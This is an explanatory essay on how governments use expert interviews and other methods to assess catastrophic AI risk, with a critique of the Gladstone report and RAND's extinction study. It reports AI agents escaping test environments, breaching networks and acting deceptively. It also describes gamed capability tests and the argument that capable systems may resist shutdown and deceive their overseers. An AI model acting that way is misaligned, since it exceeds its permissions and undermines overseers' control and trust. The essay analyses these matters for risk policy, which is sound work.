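# Expert interviews as evidence in national assessments of catastrophic AI risk

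## What national AI risk assessments are and how they use experts

In a national risk assessment, a government compares serious risks to the country, usually by likelihood and impact, to set priorities for prevention and preparedness. Typical entries include floods, pandemics, power failures and terrorist attacks. Artificial intelligence is a recent addition and is hard to assess because the most alarming outcome, very large harm involving AI, has not happened anywhere. Governments therefore have to rely largely on expert opinion to estimate how likely such a catastrophe is and how badly it would hurt their own country.

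In Britain, civil servants write the National Security Risk Assessment and decide its ratings, with experts advising before and after. The full assessment is classified, but ministers publish a version of it, most recently the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the process. Officials first consult scientists, practitioners and independent experts about which risks to include. A department then takes ownership of each risk and assesses its likelihood and impact over the next two to five years. Finally, panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, review the result.

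The government uses the ratings mostly for planning. Departments use the classified assessment to prepare for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and armed conflict, and the government keeps stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many emergencies share. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, its announcement of the 2026 edition, the Cabinet Office described the register as a planning tool and warned against reading it as a prediction. The register can therefore include events that officials do not expect and omit others that they have not ruled out.

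*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) separates acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or an attack, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over years. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The government assesses chronic risks by a different method in its *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them. Departments that own an acute risk, such as cyber attack, must also show how AI could make it worse. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control, meaning a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that all entries stay under review, and pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation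 and Technology, which includes such scenarios. Five months later, the guide to the new edition described new entries on data infrastructure, water systems and interference in democracy, but none on loss of control.

The United States instead requires expert opinion by law. In 2022 Congress ordered a report on global catastrophic and existential risk, to be repeated every ten years. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must supply "expert estimates" of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The Secretary must do the same for each individual threat "where reasonably feasible and credible", and must explain what limits the department's ability to assess the risk. Congress also required each federal operational plan to include an annex with a strategy for keeping civilians alive and safe in a catastrophe.

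### Who answers for the conclusions

Congress required the assessment, and the department was responsible for it. For the first report, the department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency relied on outside analysts at a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the department. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

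Other commissioned reports have no such statutory standing. The government pays for the report and sets the question, but the contractor is responsible for the content. Headlines tend to obscure who is responsible. In 2024, the company Gladstone AI delivered a report to the US State Department warning of new categories of risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) put the commissioning in its title, but commissioning a report does not mean adopting its conclusions.

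Think tanks and institutes also write reports for governments that did not commission them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing from May 2026, lists questions for US policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a policy, including "What evidence are you relying on?" Such reports can be as good as official ones, or better, but nobody in government has had to defend them, and it is worth checking who sponsored them.

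A government department's name on the cover doesn't mean that a paper states government policy either. Departments publish some research papers with explicit disclaimers that they are not government policy, and the British paper that started this line of work in 2023 is one of them.

### Why the evidence is mostly judgement

Unlike floods, AI catastrophes have no series of past events to count, though by late 2026 there is a record of smaller failures. That year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' networks. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. In one case, a combination of OpenAI's models reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according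 to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, "human-like deceptive behaviour".

These incidents are evidence that models can act outside the limits their developers set, but they are poor evidence about mass casualties. Nobody has observed several of the steps between a breached database and a national disaster, so someone has to judge how likely each one is. A fuller record of incidents would help with judging the early steps. British ministers said in October 2026 that they were looking at how organisations might report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plan had no timetable and placed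 no obligation on AI developers, and that only the victims might have to report.

Records also become outdated quickly. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, found in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that AI agents frequently got stuck in a loop. That was accurate at the time, but less than three years later agents were breaking into corporate networks. The American timetable is poorly suited to this pace. According to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*, the first report appeared at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline. The next is not due until December 2033.

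Another difficulty is that the best-informed experts are often the least impartial. The Government Office for Science noted that people inside the companies may know more about the timing and abilities of the next generation of models than anyone outside. It also noted that many of those who predict the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks) have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally cannot inspect the models. A country without leading developers of its own also needs permission from others to examine the models. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British government testers until testing in the United States was complete. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that the two governments had worked together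 to keep the access open.

Expert opinion is the available substitute for data, though not a good one, so a lot depends on how a government collects it.

### Four ways of asking

Interviews are the most open-ended method. They are usually semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer works from a prepared list of topics but can follow up freely. The result is a set of themes covering the mechanisms experts have in mind, their reasons and their disagreements. The Government Office for Science drew on more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. It called this "expert engagement" rather than interviewing, but it produced the same kind of material. For instance, the office heard two broad views on how to get from today's models to AGI. Some experts thought existing designs would be enough with more computing power, data and money, while others thought significant technical advances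 would have to come first. Their predictions for when AGI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. A minister can learn from this that experts disagree widely, and why. But conversations with a selected group of this size cannot establish how many experts in the field hold each view.

In an expert survey, many people separately answer the same fixed questionnaire, and their answers form a distribution of opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the answers of 111 national security practitioners on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was a supporter and partner of the project. Such a distribution describes the people who answered, and practitioners in defence and intelligence may not see the same dangers as machine-learning researchers. The Government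 Office for Science was wary of the surveys it reviewed because their different questions and definitions made them hard to compare, and some had small samples, poor design or a risk of selection bias. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068.

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for producing probabilities by obtaining and combining experts' quantitative judgements and their uncertainty, often over several rounds with feedback. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by researchers at MIT, experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A figure like this fits easily in a risk register, but it is also easy to quote without its assumptions. The Government Office for Science thought quantitative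 forecasts were a limited tool, prone to draw on a narrow pool of expertise, and stronger when combined with qualitative insight.

Members of expert panels read the published research, debate what it supports, and issue findings that have passed review. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. It produced a preliminary report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026. Breadth gives panels authority but makes them slower. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* summarises a proposal to split the work between a slower UN process that builds consensus among governments and a separate body that assesses extreme risks on shorter deadlines. A panel that only reviews research also cannot provide a figure that the research lacks.

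### From one discussion paper to a crowded field

The British government was early to combine several of these methods. In late October 2023, a week before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on the most capable general-purpose models. The paper's eight outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned of extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing inflated claims about AI.

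The acknowledgements in the UK government's *Frontier AI* state that the reviewers on that panel "only provided comments for consideration" and that the text represents neither their views nor government policy. The paper therefore can't be cited as a position on which Bengio and Narayanan agreed. It also had a narrower aim than a risk assessment. The government wanted to explain why it believed more research was needed, so the paper concentrates on evidence for risks, though it acknowledges that some experts thought some of those risks were overstated. That focus is fair in an argument for research funding, but it makes the paper a weak basis for a risk rating, which requires weighing the evidence on both sides.

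The Government Office for Science came closer to a judgement on catastrophe in its annex. It found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems, but added that many experts thought this very unlikely, with few plausible routes to it. It also wrote five scenarios for 2030 with help from more than 30 experts, and left out largely benign ones because it wanted policymakers to practise on hard cases. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

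At the summit the UK government commissioned Bengio to chair an international review that would summarise existing research "rather than producing new material". The review became the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition, published in February 2026, had over 100 expert authors. It made no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, also raised possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that evade human control in his October 2025 annual threat update, which the House of Lords Library quotes. He added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

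### What counts as catastrophic

These bodies all write about catastrophe but set very different thresholds for it. Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events consequential enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and reserved "existential" for human extinction. The experts in the MIT study used a much lower threshold, which the summary illustrates with more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Those two examples differ greatly in severity, since a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage while killing a tiny fraction of a million people. In the British register, "catastrophic" is the top level of a five-point impact scale and includes a national power outage. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for an earlier edition explains that scores mainly reflect harm inside the country,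 even when the event happens abroad.

None of the three gives officials the likelihood of an AI catastrophe for one country. The British scale is national, but the government does not use it for AI as a chronic risk. The American definition concerns the whole world. The MIT probabilities are about AI, but the threshold in the summary is not specific to any country. Interviews, surveys, elicitations and panels can each help officials estimate the national likelihood or justify saying that nobody can yet estimate it. Which of these methods can support a statement about a country's risk?

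## Matching each conclusion to the evidence it needs

Reports on AI risk draw at least six kinds of conclusion, often several in one paragraph, and evidence that is ample for one can be nearly useless for another. For example, an engineer who watched a safety test fail can establish that such tests sometimes fail, but not how many people in her field are worried about these failures or how likely a disaster is by 2030.

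| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What a few well-placed interviewees can add |
|---|---|---|
| A danger or weakness exists | One confirmed case | Often enough, if they saw it themselves and something else backs them up |
| How a harm could unfold | A chain of steps, with a check on each by someone who knows that step | Steps that others have missed, and reasons why some steps would fail |
| How widely experts hold a view | The same question put to a defined group, with a record of who did not answer | The range of views, without proportions |
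| How probable an event is | A defined event, period and place, plus past frequencies or a structured elicitation | Reasons why the figure might be high or low |
| How severe it would be | Estimates of who and what is exposed, and of physical limits on the damage | Overlooked effects, if they know the field where the damage would fall |
| What should be done | A comparison of options and their costs, and a decision about how much risk to accept | Practical obstacles and likely objections |

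Interviews can most easily establish that something exists or has happened, because one true case is enough. If a company ran an experimental agent without monitoring last March, one honest person who was there can establish that, however the interviewer found them. Hand-picking interviewees even helps, since most people in the field were not there. But twenty interviewees who have never seen a problem do not show that it doesn't exist.

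To claim that most researchers fear loss of control, someone has to define who counts as a researcher, put the same question to all of them or to a random sample, and record who didn't reply. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, did roughly this in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers wrote individually to every author they could contact from a set of leading publication venues. They kept the topic vague in the invitation so that the most worried researchers would not be the most eager to reply, and they received 2,778 responses. If an interviewer finds that 15 of her 20 interviewees are worried, she has learned about those 20 people, but the proportion may partly reflect whom she already knew.

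Interviewees will often give a probability when asked. The figure means little unless it refers to a defined period, place and event, with the event clear enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. Most conversations leave at least one of these open. One person quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) dismissed estimates of doom as "gut feeling". That is unfair to people who reason carefully towards their numbers, but a reader who sees only the number can't tell how carefully it was reached. Structured elicitation exists largely to deal with this problem.

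Interviews are much better at showing how a harm could unfold, because each expert can correct the part of the story they know. Exercises take this further by having people act the story out. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND researchers ran with 119 officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. The designers assumed the release, so the exercises can help a government prepare for one but are not evidence of how likely it is.

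Severity is often a question for people outside AI. Hospital planners and grid engineers are better placed to estimate how many patients would die in a week without electricity, and an AI researcher's estimate is about as useful as any layperson's. Recommendations need the most support, because a danger can be real, likely and severe while a proposed law does nothing to reduce it, or reduces it but imposes burdens the public would refuse to accept.

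### What experts saw and what they expect

The same interviewee may be a strong source for one claim and a weak source for another. An interviewer can check an observation such as "We ran the agent with no monitoring" against logs, emails or a second witness. Nobody can check a prediction such as "Sooner or later one of these agents will get out" at the time of the interview, so its value depends on the reasoning behind it and on how accurate the speaker's earlier predictions were. Working inside a laboratory makes someone much better at observing what happens there, and may make them slightly better at forecasting.

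Many of the statements that matter most combine what the interviewee has observed with what they infer. An employee who says that her company's security would not stop a foreign intelligence service has seen the security measures, but she probably hasn't seen what the service can do. A careful report separates the two parts before drawing on either. The interviewer can help by asking "Did you see that yourself?", which is easy to forget when the interviewee is eminent.

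### The Gladstone report

The report that Gladstone AI delivered to the US State Department in February 2024 is a good test of the scheme because it contains all six kinds of conclusion and relied heavily on interviews. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* describes the report's origins. The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on weapons risks, wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. It put out a tender in October 2022, after briefings from Gladstone. Gladstone, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract.

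Harris, Harris and Beall spent thirteen months on *Defense in Depth* (2024). Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who had founded an AI company, and Mark Beall is a former Defense Department official. A disclaimer on the first page says that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views are not those of the department or the government.

The authors consulted more than 200 people. They list officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security and computing experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the team already knew the field's main contributors, many personally, and tried to reach every important group with informed views, including people sceptical of AI risk. The team also held workshops where weapons experts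 from across the US government challenged the draft analysis and recommendations. This was a purposive sample, meaning that the authors chose interviewees for what they knew or represented, which was a sensible way to find dangers.

The way the authors cited these people is less satisfactory. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* describes excerpts from private conversations, with neither the employee nor the company named. There was a decent reason for this, since Jeremie Harris said that many of the employees expected to lose their influence over company decisions if they spoke publicly. But a reader can't tell whether three alarming stories come from three companies or from one, and nobody outside the project can check.

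The executive summary describes two main dangers. People could use advanced AI as a weapon, or its developers could lose control of it. The authors argue that competition between companies makes both dangers worse by rewarding speed over safety. They conclude that the US government has a "clear and urgent need" to intervene, and propose five lines of effort, beginning with interim safeguards and ending with an international agency.

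### Five conclusions and their support

The paper warns that developers can easily manipulate tests for dangerous abilities in a model. A developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust the model to pass, and it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove it. The paper cites a person with "direct knowledge" of one company's practices who judged that the company was doing this. This evidence suits the claim fairly well, because the technical argument shows that cheating is possible and an insider is well placed to know whether it has happened. But a single anonymous witness is weak support for such a serious accusation, and a document or a second witness would have made it much stronger. Even then, the evidence would show cheating at only one company, not how common it is.

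Their conclusion about theft also starts from interviews. They reported that many technical staff privately thought security at many of the companies could not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Staff know where the weak points are, so this is good evidence that weak points existed. They then judged that attempts to steal models were "likely to succeed" without direct government support, if they had not succeeded already. This is a forecast about attackers, which interviews with defenders can't support. Hiring professional testers to attempt a break-in would have provided real evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, a long and broadly sympathetic review, noted that nobody had yet reported a stolen model. His presumption that no one had made a serious attempt is also a guess.

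The claim that attracted the most attention was that many employees were far more worried than their companies admitted. "Many" implies a proportion, and the project had no means of measuring one. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. A project with that reputation will hear more from worried people than from contented ones. Mowshowitz noted that the passage on companies' poor preparations for loss of control drew on three people out of about 200 consulted, and that a sceptic could take them for the three most worried. He believed the concern was real because he had heard it from other sources, but he wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their company was unprepared.

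Better evidence of staff concern came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The letter makes it hard to maintain that only a few malcontents were worried. But the signatories chose themselves, so it doesn't show what proportion of staff were worried either, and employees can want such tools without thinking that their own employer is careless.

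The Gladstone team also "quietly polled a handful" of researchers at the leading companies in December 2023 about the chance of ending up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome during 2024. The answers ran from 4% to 20%, according to a thread by Edouard Harris that Mowshowitz reproduces. *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a March 2024 CNN story by Egan, describes the event differently, as an AI incident that could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in that year. These are different questions, because the world could be on a path to catastrophe without anyone noticing, and Mowshowitz pointed out that an election swung by AI might count as global and irreversible.

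The authors rightly warned that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias, so the range doesn't belong in a national risk rating. The uneventful end of 2024 doesn't settle whether the researchers were wrong, since even a 20% estimate leaves an 80% chance that nothing happens.

Gladstone's largest conclusion was that advanced AI creates risks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction, partly because it may become uncontrollable. The argument for loss of control is that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a system that is very good at reaching its goals will tend to pursue both, and may resist shutdown and deceive the people in charge of it. Experts can usefully propose, attack and refine this kind of argument about mechanism in interviews. According to Mowshowitz, the Gladstone authors acknowledged that they had to rely on theory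 because direct evidence was lacking either way.

Some of that evidence now exists. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that AI systems had escaped from test environments, which an interviewee in 2023 could only have predicted. The later steps towards catastrophe are still theoretical. Some months before those announcements, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios.

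The comparison with weapons of mass destruction is harder to defend, because it is a claim about scale. In the executive summary, Harris and colleagues support it with four references: their own earlier survey of the technology, a theoretical paper on why optimal strategies tend to seek power, a tweet predicting much worse malware within a year or two, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive. None of the last three estimates deaths or damage. A footnote defines catastrophic risks as those ranging up to human extinction but gives no lower limit, so a reader can't tell how bad an event must be to qualify. The workshops with weapons experts could have produced estimates of deaths or damage, but the summary contains none.

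Interviewing more people would not have solved these problems. Even after speaking to 2,000 people in the same way, the authors could not have calculated the percentage of staff who were worried, because they would not have asked a defined group a standard question. The total number of interviewees also doesn't apply to every claim in the report. News stories attributed the findings to "more than 200" people, but a handful supplied the probabilities and one supplied the allegation about gaming tests. To judge a claim, a reader needs to know how many people support it and what each of them was in a position to know.

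### From the danger to the remedy

The recommendations went well beyond anything the US government had tried. TIME reported proposals to make it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power and to require government permission for models somewhat below it. It also reported a proposal to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, the numerical parameters that make a trained model work, with prison as a possible penalty.

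Harris and colleagues wrote that they believed their measures were proportionate to the size and urgency of the risk, but they also listed its timescale and degree as "highly uncertain". It is difficult to show that a measure is proportionate to a risk of unknown size. Their better argument is that a plan should leave a wide margin of safety because the worst outcomes are extreme and irreversible. Many people would accept that because they value caution, but 200 conversations can't settle how much a country should value it.

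The details also needed evidence that interviews about danger don't produce. In the report's example scheme, the tier of models too risky to develop began at 10^25 computing operations for training. Mowshowitz cited an estimate that OpenAI had used about 2.1 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which was already on sale, so the example would have put an existing product in that tier. He thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic limit. A reply on the authors' behalf said the numbers only illustrated how a regulator might calculate thresholds. Mowshowitz answered that people would treat them as proposals anyway, and the press coverage seems to support him.

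He also thought the authors had left out the best arguments against regulation: that governments tend to regulate badly, and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage. A comparison of options has to include those possibilities. The authors conceded that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed vetting by specialists, and Egan noted their warning that regulation could be harmful if the technology developed more slowly than expected.

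Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME in March 2024 that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without an outside shock. The government has not banned them so far. The State Department did not answer TIME's question about whether the bureau had added AI to its list of monitored risks, the decision the report was meant to inform.

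The next administration took a different approach. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Kelly objected in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan makes AGI more likely to emerge before its developers are ready to contain it. Congress has not created the licensing agency that Gladstone proposed. None of this counts against the findings in Gladstone's report, since governments often reject well-supported advice.

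### The critics and the authors' reply

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, objected that the field lacks science. This objection is hard to answer when applied to the probabilities and the claims about scale, because nobody had a tested method for producing either. It applies less to the reports of poor security, because an auditor can check whether a company protects its models without a science of catastrophe. David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more generous in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), saying he saw a lot of hype in the report but also a lot of real threats.

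Jeremie Harris's defence to Egan was that a growing body of evidence, including empirical research presented at leading AI conferences, suggested that systems above some level of ability could become uncontrollable. If that research is strong, the conclusion should rest on it, with the interviews as background. Edouard Harris argued differently to TIME, comparing the industry's record so far to surviving a round of Russian roulette and taking that as a reason to pull the trigger again. He is right that a lack of disasters with weaker models is little evidence about stronger ones, but his comparison assumes that the danger exists, which the sceptics dispute.

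Edouard Harris wrote in his thread that he and his coauthors began with concerns but no preconceptions, and looked for reasons to change their minds. He and his brother told VentureBeat that they had founded Gladstone to give the government technical advice independent of big technology companies and ideological groups. But TIME reported that the plan recommends heavy spending on educating officials about AI, which is Gladstone's business, and that Beall had left the company to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. These facts don't make any finding false, but they are reasons to prefer the findings that someone else can check.

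Mowshowitz's criticism is perhaps the most telling because he agreed with most of the authors' view of the danger. He thought their account could help a newcomer take the subject seriously but gave an informed sceptic no reason to change position, since he would expect frightening quotations whatever the true state of the companies. He wanted evidence that was more systematic and harder to slant.

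### RAND's three routes to extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined the worst case without collecting opinions about its likelihood. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, described the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

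The three of them doubted that extinction forecasts, which often fall between 0 and 10% by 2100, were much use to policymakers. In Vermeer's account, they used their expertise to work through physical quantities, and the conclusions do not depend on how many experts agree. Unlike with an anonymous interview, anyone who doubts a step can redo it.

The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, people are too numerous and too scattered for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. They found disease more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality.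 The main obstacle would then be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

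The team also concluded that, to cause extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an aim, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build a system with all four abilities, perhaps without meaning to. He concluded overall that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. This is a conclusion about mechanism and severity, and he attached no probability to it. The team excluded everything short of extinction, so the study also gives no estimate of a country's chance of losing a million people.

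In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, criticized RAND's choice of extinction routes. The group saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of. It also argued that the RAND team had skipped the most important step, loss of control. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

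The objection is strong against any reassuring reading of the RAND work, because ruling out three routes to catastrophe would not rule out a fourth. It does not weaken the team's warnings about engineered diseases and industrial gases, because close study of a route can show that it is feasible, whatever else an AI might do.

Vermeer then argued against halting AI development as a precaution, saying that people care a great deal about its likely benefits. In his account of the three cases, he did not estimate those benefits or how much a halt would reduce the danger. His advice may be sound, but like Gladstone's call for licences, it needs a comparison of benefits and drawbacks that is missing from the research behind it.

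## Choosing interviewees and deciding how many are enough

No profession understands the whole path from an AI model to a national disaster. People who build models know what the systems can do and how companies test them, and safety researchers study how control over them could fail. But a biologist is needed to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and the engineers who run a power station know best what an intruder could do to it. A government also needs people who know its institutions, such as the official who would order a city's hospitals to evacuate, or the regulator who knows which banks rely on the same cloud provider.

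Researchers usually define experts by their credentials, which is a crude method. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Instrumental convergence is the power-seeking argument behind Gladstone's warning about loss of control. The safety researchers in the sample knew such ideas better but were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

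The groups also disagreed about the danger. Field asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one Cambridge fellowship, so the exact scores are unreliable. The gap is still wide enough to matter when choosing interviewees. Fifteen safety researchers and five industry people with these average views would average about 2.1, close to "disagree". Five safety researchers and fifteen industry people would average about 3.1, roughly neutral.

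Stricter criteria have the opposite problem, because people who have studied an idea closely are often those who already took it seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found some of their interviewees by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster. They included published critics of the idea, which helps, but the search would miss a researcher who thinks it too silly to write about.

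Job titles can be a better guide than publications when choosing interviewees from infrastructure and government. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 senior leaders in government and industry about staff using AI informally in critical infrastructure. The researchers chose senior people because people in those roles see how such use conflicts with security controls and legal duties, and they recruited them through professional networks. Senior leaders may not know how frontline staff use AI, so a sample like this would benefit from a few operators too.

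### A selection grid

A selection grid is a table of the kinds of people an assessment needs, drawn up before anyone sends an invitation. It should cover fields, employers and opposing views. A grid for a national assessment of AI catastrophe might look like this:

| Field | What they can judge | Employers to cover | Disagreement to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model building | What systems can do now and may do soon | Leading companies, their former staff, universities | Whether progress will continue at its present speed |
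| AI safety | How control could fail and how well safeguards work | Companies, government testers, non-profits | Whether present methods could control much stronger systems |
| Weapons and cyber defence | Whether an attack would work in practice | Defence laboratories, security firms, health agencies | Whether AI removes the main obstacle for an attacker |
| Infrastructure | How far a failure would spread and how long repairs would take | Power, water, telecoms and hospital operators | Whether staff could keep services running by hand |
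| National institutions | Who would decide, with what powers and how fast | Ministries, regulators, emergency services, local government | Whether existing emergency plans would work |

Twenty interviews give only four people per row, so the interviewer can't fill every combination, and the grid is mainly useful for showing which ones are missing. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current and four former researchers from leading AI companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits. That is a good spread of employers for a study of whether AI could automate AI research. In a national assessment, however, all 25 would fall into the first two rows, and none of them could say how long the country could run without its payment systems.

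Interviewing people from different employers affected what Field and colleagues found. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees also said their coworkers tended to share their views. An interviewer who had spoken only to company researchers could easily have reported agreement among experts.

Recruiters can also adjust the mix of interviewees as they go. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of AI safety and ethics researchers, drew mainly on people who had attended one conference, but the team searched for people who had written influential papers when an area was short of interviewees. The 17 interviewees were six technical researchers, five who studied AI's interaction with society, four in governance, and two in ethics and other normative work. With only two people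 in a category, it is hard to tell whether their views are typical of the field.

Some categories of expert include very few people in a given country. If only three engineers know how to restart the country's electricity grid after a total blackout, the interviewer should try to speak to all three. The interviewer then has no sample size to choose, but a refusal by even one of them is a serious loss.

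### Referrals, refusals and financial interests

Interviewers often ask each interviewee to suggest others. This is efficient in a small field where people ignore emails from strangers, but it tends to keep the sample within one social circle. Ten of Field and colleagues' 25 interviewees came through referrals or through contacts from a training programme in AI safety research. The team asked for people who "might have a different angle, or disagree". This is a good request, but people can only recommend critics they know, and will probably choose ones they respect. An interviewer can limit this bias by starting several chains of referrals in different fields and recording who recommended whom.

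Refusals skew a sample less visibly. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about six in seven did not take part. As in surveys, those who decline may differ from those who accept. *Studying People to Study AI* acknowledges that the people who volunteered for its interviews were probably already engaged in research with human participants, the subject of the interviews. It helps to log invitations and refusals for each cell of the grid, because a balanced invitation list can still produce a sample of eight safety researchers and one water engineer.

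For *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, AI Impacts contacted researchers it knew or knew of, and everyone it interviewed was worried about AI risk and worked at least partly on reducing it. The group warned that its interviewees therefore had an incentive to see the evidence as stronger than it was, and that readers should not treat the series as an unbiased review. A government could still use these interviews to learn the best arguments for concern, but it would need other sources for the best replies.

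Interviewees in every row of the grid have financial interests. Sceptics in Field and colleagues' study said that AI companies have reason to exaggerate their systems' abilities to please investors. One company researcher said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Safety organisations raise money from donors who think the danger is real. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave almost nobody who has worked with an unreleased model, so it makes more sense to ask interviewees about their employers, shares and grants and record the answers next to their claims. An employee who says that the company's safeguards are weak is speaking against a financial interest, so that claim usually deserves more weight than a colleague's praise for the safeguards.

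*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is an MIT-led study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The core team declared no competing interests but acknowledged that some panellists might have them. To limit the influence of those interests, the team kept responses anonymous and reported only combined results. Anonymity frees panellists to disagree with their employers, but it does not change beliefs they sincerely hold after years in jobs that rewarded those beliefs. Averaging removes such biases only if they point in different directions.

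### When new interviews stop adding themes

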